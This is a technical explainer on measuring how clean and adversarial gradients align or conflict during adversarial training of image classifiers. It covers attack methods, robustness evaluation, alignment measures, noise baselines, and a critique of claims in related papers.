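# Gradient alignment between clean and adversarial examples as a measure of conflict in adversarial training

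## What are clean and adversarial gradients, and why compare them?

Adversarial training is a method for making neural networks, most often image classifiers, resistant to adversarial examples by training them on such examples. These are inputs that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly to a human eye, so that the network gives a wrong answer. The method is among the few defences that have remained effective against strong attacks, but a network trained this way usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs than the same network trained in the standard way. One proposed explanation is that the gradients that drive training may point in different directions for ordinary and altered inputs, so that a change to the network which improves its answers on one kind of input worsens them on the other. Researchers test this idea by computing both gradients at the same moment in training and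 comparing their directions.

### Two gradients over the same weights

A classifier turns an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, into a score for each class. The scores depend on the network's weights θ, the numbers (often millions of them) that training adjusts. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the scores fit the correct label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. This loss is close to zero for a confident right answer and grows without limit as p_y approaches zero.

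The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights has one entry per weight, which gives how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. A small step against the gradient therefore lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, repeats such steps on small batches of examples.

We can also hold the weights fixed and differentiate the loss with respect to the pixels. This gives the input gradient, which has one entry per pixel value. Attackers use it because it gives the change to the image that would raise the loss fastest. The clean and adversarial gradients are both weight gradients, so they have the same number of entries and we can compare them directly. They differ only in the input used to compute the loss.

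### How an attack builds an adversarial example

An attack is a search for a perturbation δ to the input, of size at most ε, that makes L(θ, x + δ, y) as large as possible. The most common size limit, the ℓ∞ limit, lets every pixel value change by at most ε. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, researchers usually set ε to 8/255, or eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale of pixel brightness.

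The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step of full size: it shifts every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the update as

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇_x L(θ, x_t, y)) ),

where α is the step size, ∇_x L is the input gradient and Π moves any pixel that has left the permitted range back to its edge. (The attack climbs the loss; the "descent" in its name refers to the negative of the loss.) In their CIFAR-10 experiments they used seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8 for training, and twenty steps for their hardest test, the setting now known as PGD-20. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly.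 From this they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

### Adversarial training and the mixed loss

Mądry and colleagues framed training as one optimisation inside another:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the examples it produces. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images and then updates the weights using the perturbed batch.

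The second step poses a difficulty because the best perturbation depends on the weights, so an exact derivative of the inner maximum would seem to require differentiating through the attack. Danskin's theorem makes this unnecessary for continuously differentiable functions, because the gradient at the maximising δ, with δ treated as a constant, already gives a direction that lowers the maximised loss. Mądry and colleagues conceded that the theorem's conditions do not quite hold for their networks, which contain components that are not differentiable everywhere, and that PGD only approximates the maximum. They justified the method empirically, by showing that the adversarial loss fell consistently when they trained this way.

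The two gradients now have exact definitions:

- the clean gradient, g_c = ∇_θ L(θ, x, y);
- the adversarial gradient, g_a = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ, y), with δ held fixed.

*Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a common family of methods that use the mixed loss (1−λ)L_c + λL_a, where L_c is the clean loss, L_a is the adversarial loss, and λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Setting λ to 0 gives standard training, and setting it to 1 gives the method of Mądry and colleagues. For values in between, each update follows the weighted average of the clean and adversarial gradients, (1−λ)g_c + λg_a, and the angle between the two gradients determines how much of each remains in the average.

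*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits the error under attack into the error on clean inputs and a "boundary error", the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. The paper's method, TRADES, builds on this split by training on the clean loss plus a weighted penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on x and on x + δ.

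### Measuring robustness, and what it costs

Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on unperturbed inputs. Robust accuracy is the share of correct answers under a named attack. The attack must be named because a weak one makes any network look robust. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by a large constant leaves every decision unchanged, but it moves p_y so close to 1 on correctly classified images that the input gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model whose input gradients were almost all zeros for this reason, and they obtained a much more accurate estimate of its robustness just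 by dividing the scores by a constant.

This is a case of gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the input gradients don't help find them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists other defences that cause gradient masking, including those that use non-differentiable operations and those that randomise the network or its input. According to *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022), the problem with such defences is that they exploit weaknesses in particular attacks but don't remove the adversarial examples.

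To address this, Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each new defence. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that does not change when the network's scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, is an existing gradient-based attack of a different design. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs, so useless gradients do not hinder it. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers, robust accuracy was lower than published in all but two cases, and by more than 10% for 13 models. Even a conventional adversarially trained network scores lower under AutoAttack than under PGD alone. *ExGrad* (2026), by Ye, Zhou and colleagues, reports 53.41% for one such network under PGD-20 and 49.12% under AutoAttack.

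Masking can also make the comparison of gradients misleading. Researchers usually compute g_a on an image perturbed by PGD. If PGD fails, the perturbed image may have nearly the same effect on the network as the clean one, and g_a will then resemble g_c. Close agreement between the two gradients can therefore result from a failed attack as well as from successful training.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, shows the trade-off on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. A WideResNet-28-10 (a widely used image network) with standard training reaches 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% under AutoAttack. A network of the same architecture with adversarial training reaches 92.44% and 67.31%. The 2.34-point drop probably understates the loss in clean accuracy from adversarial training, because the second network also had 20 million synthetic training images. The drop was larger in early work, where the clean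 accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network fell from 95.2% to 87.3%.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the leaderboard's models with standard models of the same or a closely related architecture. For CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ limit, the leaderboard's models had lower clean accuracy by an average of 7.59 points across all 96 models, and 7.92 points across the 41 matched to a standard model of exactly the same architecture. On CIFAR-100, the average gap for exact matches was 13.96 points, though this covered only ten models. These averages are approximate because the standard accuracies come from published papers and model collections with differing training recipes, but only a large error in them would eliminate the gap.

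Some of the drop in clean accuracy under adversarial training may come from the data rather than the training method. Zhang and colleagues give a toy example in which the inputs are points on a line and the correct label alternates between stripes of width ε. A classifier that has learned the stripes makes no errors on clean inputs, but its error under attack is 100% because an attacker can push any point into the neighbouring stripe. A classifier that always predicts "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. No training procedure could combine the first classifier's clean accuracy with the second's robustness. Real photographs need not behave like this, and comparing gradients addresses the narrower question of whether reducing either the clean or the adversarial loss raises the other at a given point in training.

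### What the inner product predicts

Suppose that one training step uses only adversarial inputs. The weights move from θ to θ − ηg_a, where η is the step size. For a small step, the change in any smooth function is approximately its gradient multiplied entry by entry with the movement and summed, so the clean loss becomes

L_c(θ − ηg_a) ≈ L_c(θ) − η⟨g_c, g_a⟩.

The angle brackets denote the inner product of the two gradients. If it is positive, the step that lowers the adversarial loss also lowers the clean loss. If it is zero, the clean loss does not change to first order. If it is negative, the clean loss rises, which is gradient conflict in the strict sense. Likewise, a step along −g_c changes the adversarial loss by the same −η⟨g_c, g_a⟩, as long as the perturbation stays fixed.

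Suppose a network has two weights, with g_c = (1, 0) and g_a = (−0.5, 1). The inner product is −0.5. A step of size 0.1 along −g_a lowers the adversarial loss by about 0.125 and raises the clean loss by about 0.05. But an update on the mixed loss with λ = 0.5 moves against the average gradient, (0.25, 0.5), which lowers the clean loss by 0.025 and the adversarial loss by 0.0375. So a conflict between the gradients does not by itself mean that training damages clean accuracy. It may only slow progress, since a step of the same size along −g_c alone would have lowered the clean loss by 0.1.

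The general condition follows from the same approximation. A mixed step changes the clean loss by about

−η[ (1−λ)‖g_c‖² + λ⟨g_c, g_a⟩ ],

where ‖g_c‖ is the length of the clean gradient. With equal weights, the clean loss rises only if the inner product is negative and larger in size than ‖g_c‖². That is easier to satisfy when the adversarial gradient is much the longer of the two, as it may be once the network fits its clean training images well and g_c has shrunk. The lengths of the gradients matter here as well as the angle, which is why the literature has more than one measure of conflict.

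The argument is limited to small steps, and training steps are large enough for the curvature of the loss to matter. It also applies only to the batch used to compute the gradients, while the accuracy figures above come from test images. Finally, it predicts changes in loss, not whether images are classified correctly. Ye and colleagues emphasize this last limit. Whether an image survives an attack depends on its margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others, and a step can lower the adversarial loss of a batch while shrinking the margin of some images in it. They therefore argue that the angle between the two loss gradients is not enough to choose an update. Measuring the angle still takes little compute and directly tests whether the two losses compete at a given step.

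### "Conflict" and "entanglement"

Work on clean and adversarial inputs mostly uses the phrase "gradient conflict". Xue and colleagues, who say they were the first to observe this conflict in adversarial training, use the phrase loosely to cover varying degrees of disagreement between the gradients, not only a negative inner product.

"Gradient entanglement" comes from a different field. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) coined it in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* for an effect that occurs when language models are trained on pairs of responses, one preferred and one dispreferred. Direct preference optimisation, a common method of this kind, widens the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities. Using the same first-order expansion, Yuan and colleagues found that one step changes the preferred log-probability by about C(‖g_p‖² − ⟨g_p, g_d⟩) and the dispreferred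 one by about C(⟨g_p, g_d⟩ − ‖g_d‖²), where g_p and g_d are the gradients of the preferred and dispreferred log-probabilities and C is a positive constant. Each change depends on the other response's gradient through the inner product. If the inner product exceeds the smaller of the two squared lengths, both probabilities rise or both fall, even though the gap between them widens.

Preference training is meant to raise one quantity and lower the other, so a large positive inner product between their gradients is harmful. The same coupling occurs in adversarial training, but there a negative inner product is harmful because training is meant to lower both losses. "Entanglement" also has unrelated uses in machine learning, where it often describes internal representations that mix several properties of the input.

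## How is the alignment of the two gradients measured?

Basic adversarial training computes only g_a, and training on the mixed loss usually computes only the weighted sum of the two gradients. To compare them, a researcher therefore has to pause training and compute each one separately at the same weights.

### The procedure

1. Fix the weights. Take the network as it stands and do not update it until both gradients are complete.
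2. Build the perturbation by running an attack, such as PGD, on a batch of images at those weights.
3. Detach the perturbed images, which means telling the software to treat them as constants. Otherwise it may differentiate through the steps of the attack as well, and the result is no longer g_a as defined above.
4. Run two backward passes (the computation that produces a gradient), one on the clean images and one on the perturbed images, with the same labels. Clear the stored gradients before each pass. Common software adds every new gradient to the stored one, so a forgotten reset mixes the two.
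5. Flatten each gradient. The software returns one array per layer or group of weights, and these have to be joined into a single long vector, in the same order both times.
6. Compare the two vectors.

The clean and adversarial passes should differ only in the perturbation. Both should use the same random crops and flips, and the same dropout (the random switching-off of units during training) if the network uses it. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, should stay out of the calculation because it adds the same term to both gradients and tends to make them look more alike. One way to check the code is to set the perturbation budget to zero, which makes the two inputs identical, so the cosine must be 1.

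### Five measures and what they leave out

Suppose again that a network has two weights, this time with g_c = (3, 1) and g_a = (1, −2). The inner product is 3 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 1. The gradients have lengths √10 ≈ 3.16 and √5 ≈ 2.24, whose product is 7.07. The last row of the table describes an update g, which here is the average of the two gradients, (2, −0.5).

| Measure | Formula | Value | Value if both gradients shrink tenfold |
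|---|---|---|---|
| Inner product | ⟨g_c, g_a⟩ | 1 | 0.01 |
| Cosine | ⟨g_c, g_a⟩ / (‖g_c‖ ‖g_a‖) | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Conflict product μ | ‖g_c‖ ‖g_a‖ (1 − cosine) | 6.07 | 0.0607 |
| Sign-conflict share | weights with opposite signs / all weights | 50% | 50% |
| Projection p of the update g | ⟨g, g_c⟩ / ‖g_c‖² | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The sign of the inner product has the meaning given earlier, but its size is hard to interpret without knowing the gradients' lengths. For two gradients of length 1, an inner product of 1 means perfect agreement. Here it means the gradients are close to orthogonal, because gradients of these lengths can have any inner product between −7.07 and 7.07.

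The cosine does not depend on the gradients' lengths, so it can be compared between epochs and between networks. But it doesn't show whether either gradient is large enough to matter. As a gradient approaches zero, its direction also depends increasingly on which images are in the batch. *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization* (2020), which measures alignment between the gradients of different training examples, addresses the loss of information about length by dividing by the mean gradient norm instead of each gradient's own norm.

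Xue and colleagues designed μ to combine the lengths of the clean gradient g_c and the adversarial gradient g_a, each of which should fall as its loss converges, with the gradients' disagreement in direction. Because μ is a product, one small factor is enough to make it small, so they are wrong to take a small μ to imply that both losses have converged well and that the gradients agree. Multiplying out the formula gives μ = ‖g_c‖ ‖g_a‖ − ⟨g_c, g_a⟩, and shrinking both gradients tenfold reduces this a hundredfold without changing the angle. A falling μ may therefore show only that the losses have converged.

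μ can even rank two cases the wrong way round. Two gradients of length 10 with a cosine of 0.99 have a μ of 1. Two directly opposed gradients of length 0.5 have a μ of only 0.5. Any value of μ from a trained network needs the cosine and the two lengths beside it. Xue and colleagues did plot these factors separately for a small experiment on handwritten digits, but their main results on gradient conflict for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 give μ alone.

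The sign-conflict share has the opposite weakness, because it counts every weight equally, however small its gradient entries. With g_c = (10, 0.1, 0.1) and g_a = (10, −0.1, −0.1), two of the three weights conflict, yet the cosine is above 0.999. The share also falls if many entries are exactly zero, as happens when parts of a network are inactive for a batch, because a zero has no sign and so can't count as a conflict.

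Ye and colleagues use the projection p to describe a whole update. A step along −g with step size η changes the clean loss by about −ηp‖g_c‖², so p is approximately the ratio of the improvement in clean loss to the improvement from a pure clean step of the same step size. In the example, the mixed update achieves 55% of the pure clean step's improvement. A negative p means that the clean loss rises. The part of the update at right angles to g_c has no effect on p, so p contains no information about robustness.

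For an update that follows the adversarial gradient alone, p is the cosine times ‖g_a‖/‖g_c‖. If the cosine is 0.1 and g_a is twenty times longer than g_c, then p is 2, and to first order the adversarial step lowers the clean loss twice as much as the clean step. With a cosine of −0.1, the adversarial step would raise the clean loss by the same amount, so a small cosine of either sign can matter once g_c has shrunk.

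### Choices that change the answer

The gradients can be compared for single images, for mini-batches or for the full training set, and averaging can reverse the result. Suppose that one image has g_c = (1, 2) and g_a = (1, −2), and another has g_c = (1, −2) and g_a = (1, 2). Each image has a cosine of −0.6, but the average clean and adversarial gradients are both (1, 0), which gives a cosine of 1. The average describes what happens to the losses of the batch, while the per-image values show which images have conflicting gradients. Xue and colleagues measure the cosine on each mini-batch. They suspect that a subset of the training images causes most of the serious conflict, but a batch average could not confirm this, and they leave the question to future work.

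A similar problem arises across layers, because the inner product for the whole network is the sum of the inner products for its layers, and layers with long gradients dominate that sum. If both gradients have length 10 and a cosine of 0.5 in one layer, and length 1 and opposite directions in the other, the cosine for the whole network is 49/101, or about 0.49, which is only slightly below the first layer's 0.5.

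Whole-network values also depend on how the weights are scaled, which is partly arbitrary. In a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, we can multiply one layer's weights and biases by ten and divide the next layer's weights by ten without changing any output. The gradient for the first layer becomes a tenth as long, and the gradient for the second layer's weights becomes ten times as long. This changes the whole-network cosine but not the cosine within each layer's weights, which is a good reason to report both.

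Batch normalisation, a component of most image networks that rescales internal signals using their mean and variance, also complicates the measurement. In training mode, the mean and variance come from the current batch, so the network normalises the clean and adversarial batches differently, and some of the difference between g_c and g_a comes from those statistics. The gradient for one image also depends on the other images in its batch. In evaluation mode, the network rescales both batches using the same running averages stored during training, but the gradients then differ slightly from those used in training.

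A forward pass in training mode also updates batch normalisation's running averages, so measuring alignment this way changes the network unless those updates are blocked. Ye and colleagues block them during their trial steps. Xue and colleagues turned off the running averages to improve robustness, so their values of μ presumably reflect the statistics of each batch. Measurements from networks that handle batch normalisation differently are not directly comparable.

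The measured alignment depends on the attack because g_a is defined only for a given perturbation. A failed attack can make the gradients look aligned, as described above, and so can a small perturbation budget. A random starting point also changes the perturbation, and hence g_a, slightly on each run. Xue and colleagues avoided uncertainty about the attack in their experiment on handwritten digits by using a linear classifier, for which a formula gives the worst perturbation exactly. Deep networks have no such formula, so the best option is to repeat the measurement with a stronger attack and check whether the cosine changes.

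The cosine between the two gradients changes during training, sometimes a lot within one epoch (a pass through the training data). A single measurement from the last epoch is therefore weak evidence of how well the gradients aligned earlier in training.

### What a cosine near zero means

We can only tell whether a cosine of 0.05 indicates strong disagreement by comparing it with the cosine between two gradients computed without an attack.

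The lowest reference point is a pair of independent random vectors. If the vectors have d entries, their cosine has a mean of zero and typically differs from it by about 1/√d, which is about 0.0003 for ten million weights. Their sign-conflict share is 50%, give or take about 0.02 percentage points. A share of 40% or 50% is therefore no evidence that two gradients oppose each other. This includes the share of over 40% that *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Waseda, Chang and Echizen, 2024) reports for a different pair of gradients. Strongly negative cosines, however, would be very surprising between random vectors, and *Extreme Memorization* notes that they are rare in high-dimensional spaces.

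Unlike random vectors, real gradients come from the same weights and often from similar images, so the cosine between almost any two of them will differ from zero by more than 0.0003. A more useful baseline is the cosine between the gradients from two batches of clean images.

In *The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion*, Sankararaman, De and colleagues (2019) measured the cosine between the gradients of different mini-batches to study why some network designs train faster than others. They call it "gradient confusion" when these gradients are negatively correlated. At the end of every epoch, they drew 100 pairs of mini-batches of 128 images each and computed the cosine for each pair. For 16-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the cosines at the end of training were more concentrated around zero in wider networks. In deeper networks of fixed width, the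 cosines were more spread out and the lowest values were more negative.

A wide network may give a cosine near zero for two batches of ordinary photographs. Sankararaman and colleagues consider this good, because a step on one batch then barely changes the loss on the other. They also found that depth had less effect when a network had both batch normalisation and skip connections (links that carry a signal past one or more layers). The normal range of the cosine may therefore depend on the architecture.

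Much of the distance from 1 between two clean batches is sampling noise. Write each batch gradient as G + n, where G is the gradient for the full data and n is noise that depends on which images are in the batch. If the images are independent, the expected squared length of the noise is σ²/B, where B is the batch size and σ² is the value for a single image. In high dimensions the noise vectors are often nearly orthogonal to G and to each other, which gives

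cosine ≈ ‖G‖² / (‖G‖² + σ²/B).

If σ² is 1,000 times ‖G‖², the gradients of two clean batches of 128 images would have a cosine of about 0.11. With batches of 1,024, the cosine would be about 0.51, even though both pairs estimate the same gradient G.

g_c and g_a are usually computed on the same images, so they share much of their noise, and their cosine may be well above that of gradients from two separate clean batches. For a fair comparison, we can compute g_c on one batch and g_a on another. We also need two baselines, the clean–clean and adversarial–adversarial cosines, each taken across separate batches. Under the same approximation, dividing the clean–adversarial cosine by the square root of the product of the baselines estimates the cosine between the two full-data gradients. For example, a raw cosine of 0.08 with both baselines at 0.11 gives an estimate of about 0.73. The correction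 becomes unreliable when the baselines are close to zero.

Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019) provide baselines for single images in *Stiffness*. They define stiffness as whether a small step on one example lowers the loss on another, which again depends on the sign of the inner product. They report it as an average cosine and as an average sign of the inner product, where +1 means every pair agrees and 0 means agreements and disagreements balance. This sign is computed for each pair of images, whereas the sign-conflict share counts individual weights. In each experiment they trained a network, froze its weights and computed gradients for pairs from a fixed subset, typically about 500 images for tasks with ten classes.

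Images of the same class had high stiffness early in training. Images of different classes had no consistent stiffness at first but gained some as training progressed. Once the network began to overfit, both values fell towards zero, even between training images. A low cosine between clean and adversarial gradients late in training might therefore come partly from overfitting. Measuring the cosine between the gradients of different clean examples at the same epoch would reveal this.

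Fort and colleagues also found that stiffness within a class declines as the distance between the two images grows, and that the distance at which it reaches zero shrinks during training. An image and its adversarial version are much closer together than two different photographs, and at distance zero the cosine is 1 by definition. A cosine near zero would therefore be more surprising for this pair than for two separate images. The comparison is rough, because an attack moves the image in a chosen direction, while Fort and colleagues averaged over whatever directions separated the images in their sample.

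### A comparison from unlearnable data

In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) measured the cosine between clean and perturbed gradients for a different kind of perturbation, the kind that makes data unlearnable. The owner of the images alters them imperceptibly so that a network trained on them learns nothing useful about ordinary images. Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, on versions of CIFAR-10 altered by eight such methods. For each batch, they computed the average gradient on the clean images and on the altered ones, took the cosine between the two, and then averaged the cosines over the epoch.

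| Method | Before training | Epoch 1 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 5 | Epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 0.649 | −0.117 | 0.234 | 0.040 | −0.001 |
| Robust error-minimising | 0.694 | 0.997 | −0.193 | 0.348 | 0.006 |
| Targeted adversarial poisoning | 0.623 | 1.000 | 0.936 | 0.395 | −0.017 |
| Synthetic perturbations | 0.695 | 0.205 | 0.066 | 0.002 | −0.093 |
| Neural tangent generalisation attacks | 0.669 | 0.991 | 0.607 | −0.075 | −0.062 |
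| Self-ensemble protection | 0.630 | 1.000 | 0.845 | 0.330 | −0.047 |
| Autoregressive poisoning | 0.725 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.341 | −0.039 |
| Perturbation-induced linearization | 0.634 | 0.561 | 0.030 | 0.054 | −0.082 |

By the tenth epoch, every average was between −0.093 and 0.006. Liu and colleagues conclude that the gradients are nearly orthogonal, and use this to explain why altering only part of a dataset does little damage. If a fraction α of the images is altered and the two gradients are orthogonal, a training step lowers the clean loss by η(1−α)‖g_c‖², so the altered images don't affect what the model learns from the clean ones.

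The conclusion is stated more firmly than the figures justify. The argument assumes that the gradients are orthogonal throughout training, but five of the eight methods had cosines of 0.99 or more in the first epoch. The network in these measurements was also trained only on altered examples, while the argument concerns a mixture of clean and altered ones. An average cosine near zero does not show that the gradients were orthogonal on each batch, since cosines alternating between 0.5 and −0.5 would give the same average.

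The lengths of the gradients are missing too. A network that has learned to classify the altered images but not the clean ones will probably have a short gradient on the altered images and a long one on the clean images, and the direction of the short one may be mostly noise. For scale, Liu and colleagues found average cosines of 0.10 to 0.20 between the gradients of single clean images of the same class in a network trained on clean data, though this is not a matching baseline for batch averages in networks trained on altered data.

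These numbers should not be taken as estimates for adversarial training, because the perturbations were fixed before training began and were not attacks on the network whose gradients Liu and colleagues compared. Some were made using a separate network and others without any network, and several of the methods aim to make the altered images easier to classify. A network can learn a fixed pattern and then keep a low loss on the altered images, whereas in adversarial training PGD finds a new perturbation at every step.

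## When must the two gradients disagree?

Without a perturbation, the clean and adversarial gradients are identical. How much an attack can make them differ depends on its budget and on how sensitive the clean gradient is to changes in the pixels.

### How the budget limits disagreement

Xue and colleagues start from the first-order approximation

g_a ≈ g_c + Hδ,

where H is the derivative of the clean gradient with respect to the input. It has one row per weight and one column per pixel value, and each entry gives how fast one weight's gradient changes with one pixel value. Hδ is therefore roughly the change that the attack makes to the gradient.

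The limit on the conflict product μ comes from an identity that holds for any two vectors:

μ = ½‖g_a − g_c‖² − ½(‖g_a‖ − ‖g_c‖)².

The subtracted term is never negative, so μ is at most ½‖g_a − g_c‖². For the pair (3, 1) and (1, −2) used earlier, μ is 6.07 and this upper limit is 6.5.

If s is the largest factor by which H can stretch a perturbation, then ‖g_a − g_c‖ is at most about s‖δ‖, and μ is at most about ½s²‖δ‖². Under an ℓ2 limit, which caps the length of δ at ε, the bound on μ is ½s²ε². Under an ℓ∞ limit, each of the d pixel values can change by up to ε, so ‖δ‖² can reach dε² and the bound becomes ½s²dε². Xue and colleagues give a bound that grows with d²ε², which is correct but looser than necessary by a factor of d, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image.

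Doubling the budget quadruples this upper bound, but μ may grow more slowly. For example, if Hδ points in the same direction as g_c, the attack only lengthens the gradient and μ stays at zero. H also depends on the weights, so a network trained with a larger budget ends up with a different H, possibly a smaller one. The bound alone therefore can't predict how μ will differ between two trained networks.

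Under the same approximation, ⟨g_c, g_a⟩ is ‖g_c‖² + ⟨g_c, Hδ⟩. A large μ is not enough to make this negative. Hδ must also have a component opposite to g_c that is longer than g_c, so ‖Hδ‖ must exceed ‖g_c‖. This becomes easier as the network fits its clean images and g_c shrinks, provided that H doesn't shrink as quickly. For a single image, H may well shrink as quickly, because with cross-entropy both g_c and H shrink as the probability of a wrong answer falls. But the average g_c over many images can also shrink because their gradients cancel, and this need not reduce the average of Hδ.

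Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, measured the ratio ‖g_a − g_c‖/‖g_c‖, which must exceed 1 for the gradients to conflict. When they trained on CIFAR-10 with random labels, this ratio was consistently higher over the first 1,000 steps than the corresponding ratio for TRADES, which is the gradient norm of the TRADES penalty divided by that of its clean loss. The attack therefore changed the gradient substantially, but the ratio does not show the direction of the change.

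### One image compared with a batch

For a single image, we can find the sign of the inner product without any approximation. Take a classifier for two classes with one output f(x) and labels y of +1 and −1. Its cross-entropy loss is log(1 + exp(−y f(x))), and the clean gradient is

g_c = −y q(x) ∇_θ f(x),

where q(x) is the probability the network assigns to the wrong class. The adversarial gradient has the same form, with x + δ in place of x. The attack may raise q a great deal, but q is always positive and the label stays the same. The two factors of −y therefore multiply to 1, which leaves

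⟨g_c, g_a⟩ = q(x) q(x + δ) ⟨∇_θ f(x), ∇_θ f(x + δ)⟩.

The last factor, viewed as a function of two inputs, is the neural tangent kernel, a standard tool in the theory of how networks learn. It is positive if moving the weights slightly along the gradient of the output on the clean image, which raises that output, also raises the output on the perturbed image. Its sign alone determines whether the gradients for this image conflict, and that sign doesn't depend directly on whether the attack changed the network's answer.

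For a linear classifier, f(x) = w·x + b, the kernel is x·(x + δ) + 1. If all pixel values lie between 0 and 1 before and after the attack, the kernel is at least 1, so the gradients for a single image cannot conflict.

With more than two classes, the inner product becomes a sum over pairs of classes:

⟨g_c, g_a⟩ = Σ_j Σ_k e_j(x) e_k(x + δ) ⟨∇_θ f_j(x), ∇_θ f_k(x + δ)⟩.

Here f_j is the score for class j, and the error term e_j is the probability of class j, minus 1 if j is the correct class. Each error term keeps its sign under attack, but the sum also pairs the correct class with wrong ones, and these pairs have negative weights. The gradients can therefore conflict even if every kernel value is positive.

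Suppose that class 1 is correct and that the network divides its probability equally between classes 1 and 2 on the clean image, so the errors are (−0.5, 0.5, 0). The attack pushes the image towards class 3 and changes the errors to (−0.9, 0, 0.9). If the kernel values are 1 for class 1 with itself, 0.6 for classes 1 and 3, 0.6 for classes 2 and 1, and 0.1 for classes 2 and 3, the inner product of the two gradients is 0.45 × (1 − 0.6 − 0.6 + 0.1) = −0.045. An attack can therefore cause conflict by pushing an image towards a different wrong class from the one the network already confuses it with.

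In many image networks, this kind of conflict on a single image must come from layers before the final one. Each class has its own weights in the final layer, so the inner product there only pairs error terms from the same class, and these have matching signs. If the layer's inputs come from ReLU units, they are never negative, so the layer's contribution to the inner product is never negative either.

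This restriction no longer applies when we average over a batch, because the inner product of two averages includes every pairing of a clean image with a perturbed one. In a batch of 128, 128 of these pairings match an image with its own perturbed version, and the other 16,256 match it with the perturbed version of a different image. Two similar images with different labels can have a positive kernel and error terms of opposite signs, in which case their pairing contributes a negative amount to the inner product.

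A classifier with one weight shows the effect. Its score is wx, its inputs are +1 and −1 in equal numbers, and the label matches the input's sign in three-quarters of cases. The average clean loss is lowest at w = ln 3, or about 1.10. With a budget of 0.2, the average adversarial loss is lowest at about 0.75. Between these two values, increasing the weight lowers the clean loss but raises the adversarial loss, so the average gradients are exactly opposed. Yet the clean and adversarial gradients have the same sign for every input, because a budget of 0.2 is too small to change the input's sign.

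### A test with an exact attack

Xue and colleagues tested their bound on their linear classifier, which distinguishes handwritten ones from twos in MNIST. They trained it for 20 epochs on an equal mix of clean and adversarial loss, with ℓ∞ budgets ε from 0.05 to 0.3. The worst perturbation shifts every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers the correct label's score, so the adversarial loss is log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖₁)), where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights.

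They found that μ grew almost quadratically with the budget, as the bound would suggest if H stayed roughly constant. But this doesn't imply gradient conflict in the strict sense. With pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1, most pixels in these images are close to 0 or 1, so x·x is nearly as large as the sum of the pixel values. The attack can reduce x·(x + δ) below x·x by at most ε times that sum. So even at a budget of 0.3, each image's clean and adversarial gradients have a positive inner product.

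Clean and adversarial accuracy both fell as the budget and μ rose, and Xue and colleagues conclude that gradient conflict can harm both. The experiment can't establish this because a larger budget by itself makes classification harder. Testing the conclusion would require changing the conflict while keeping the budget fixed.

### Opposition at the end of training

When training on the mixed loss settles, the average update is zero:

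(1−λ)g_c + λg_a = 0.

For λ strictly between 0 and 1, this means that either both gradients are zero or they point in exactly opposite directions, with a cosine of −1. In the second case, g_a is (1−λ)/λ times as long as g_c. The one-weight classifier is an example of the second case. With equal weighting, training settles at a weight of about 0.93, where the clean gradient is −0.033 and the adversarial gradient is 0.033.

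At such a point, no small step can lower both losses, to first order. This condition is usually called Pareto stationarity. Any successful minimisation of the mixed loss must end this way unless the network can bring both gradients to zero, so it doesn't mean that the optimiser has failed. For the one-weight classifier, 0.93 is the best compromise under equal weighting. In a deep network, a stationary point may be a poor compromise, with a better one elsewhere, and we can't tell from the angle between the gradients whether it is.

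Xue and colleagues describe training as stuck when g_a = −g_c and present their own update rule as a way out, but their rule also gives an update of zero in that case. A rule that kept moving the parameters along −g_c would lower the clean loss only by raising the adversarial loss.

The argument applies to gradients averaged over the whole training set. Weight decay adds a third term to the equation, so the two gradients need not be exactly opposed. With λ = 1, training can settle once g_a is zero, whatever the value of g_c.

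Mini-batch measurements may not show the opposition, because g_c and g_a share noise. Suppose the full-data gradients are exactly opposed and both have length 1, the noise in each batch gradient has a squared length of 7.8 (the value for batches of 128 in the earlier example), and the two noise vectors have a correlation of 0.5. The expected inner product is then −1 + 3.9 = 2.9, and the typical cosine is about 0.33. The cosine can therefore be positive on every batch even when it is −1 on the full data.

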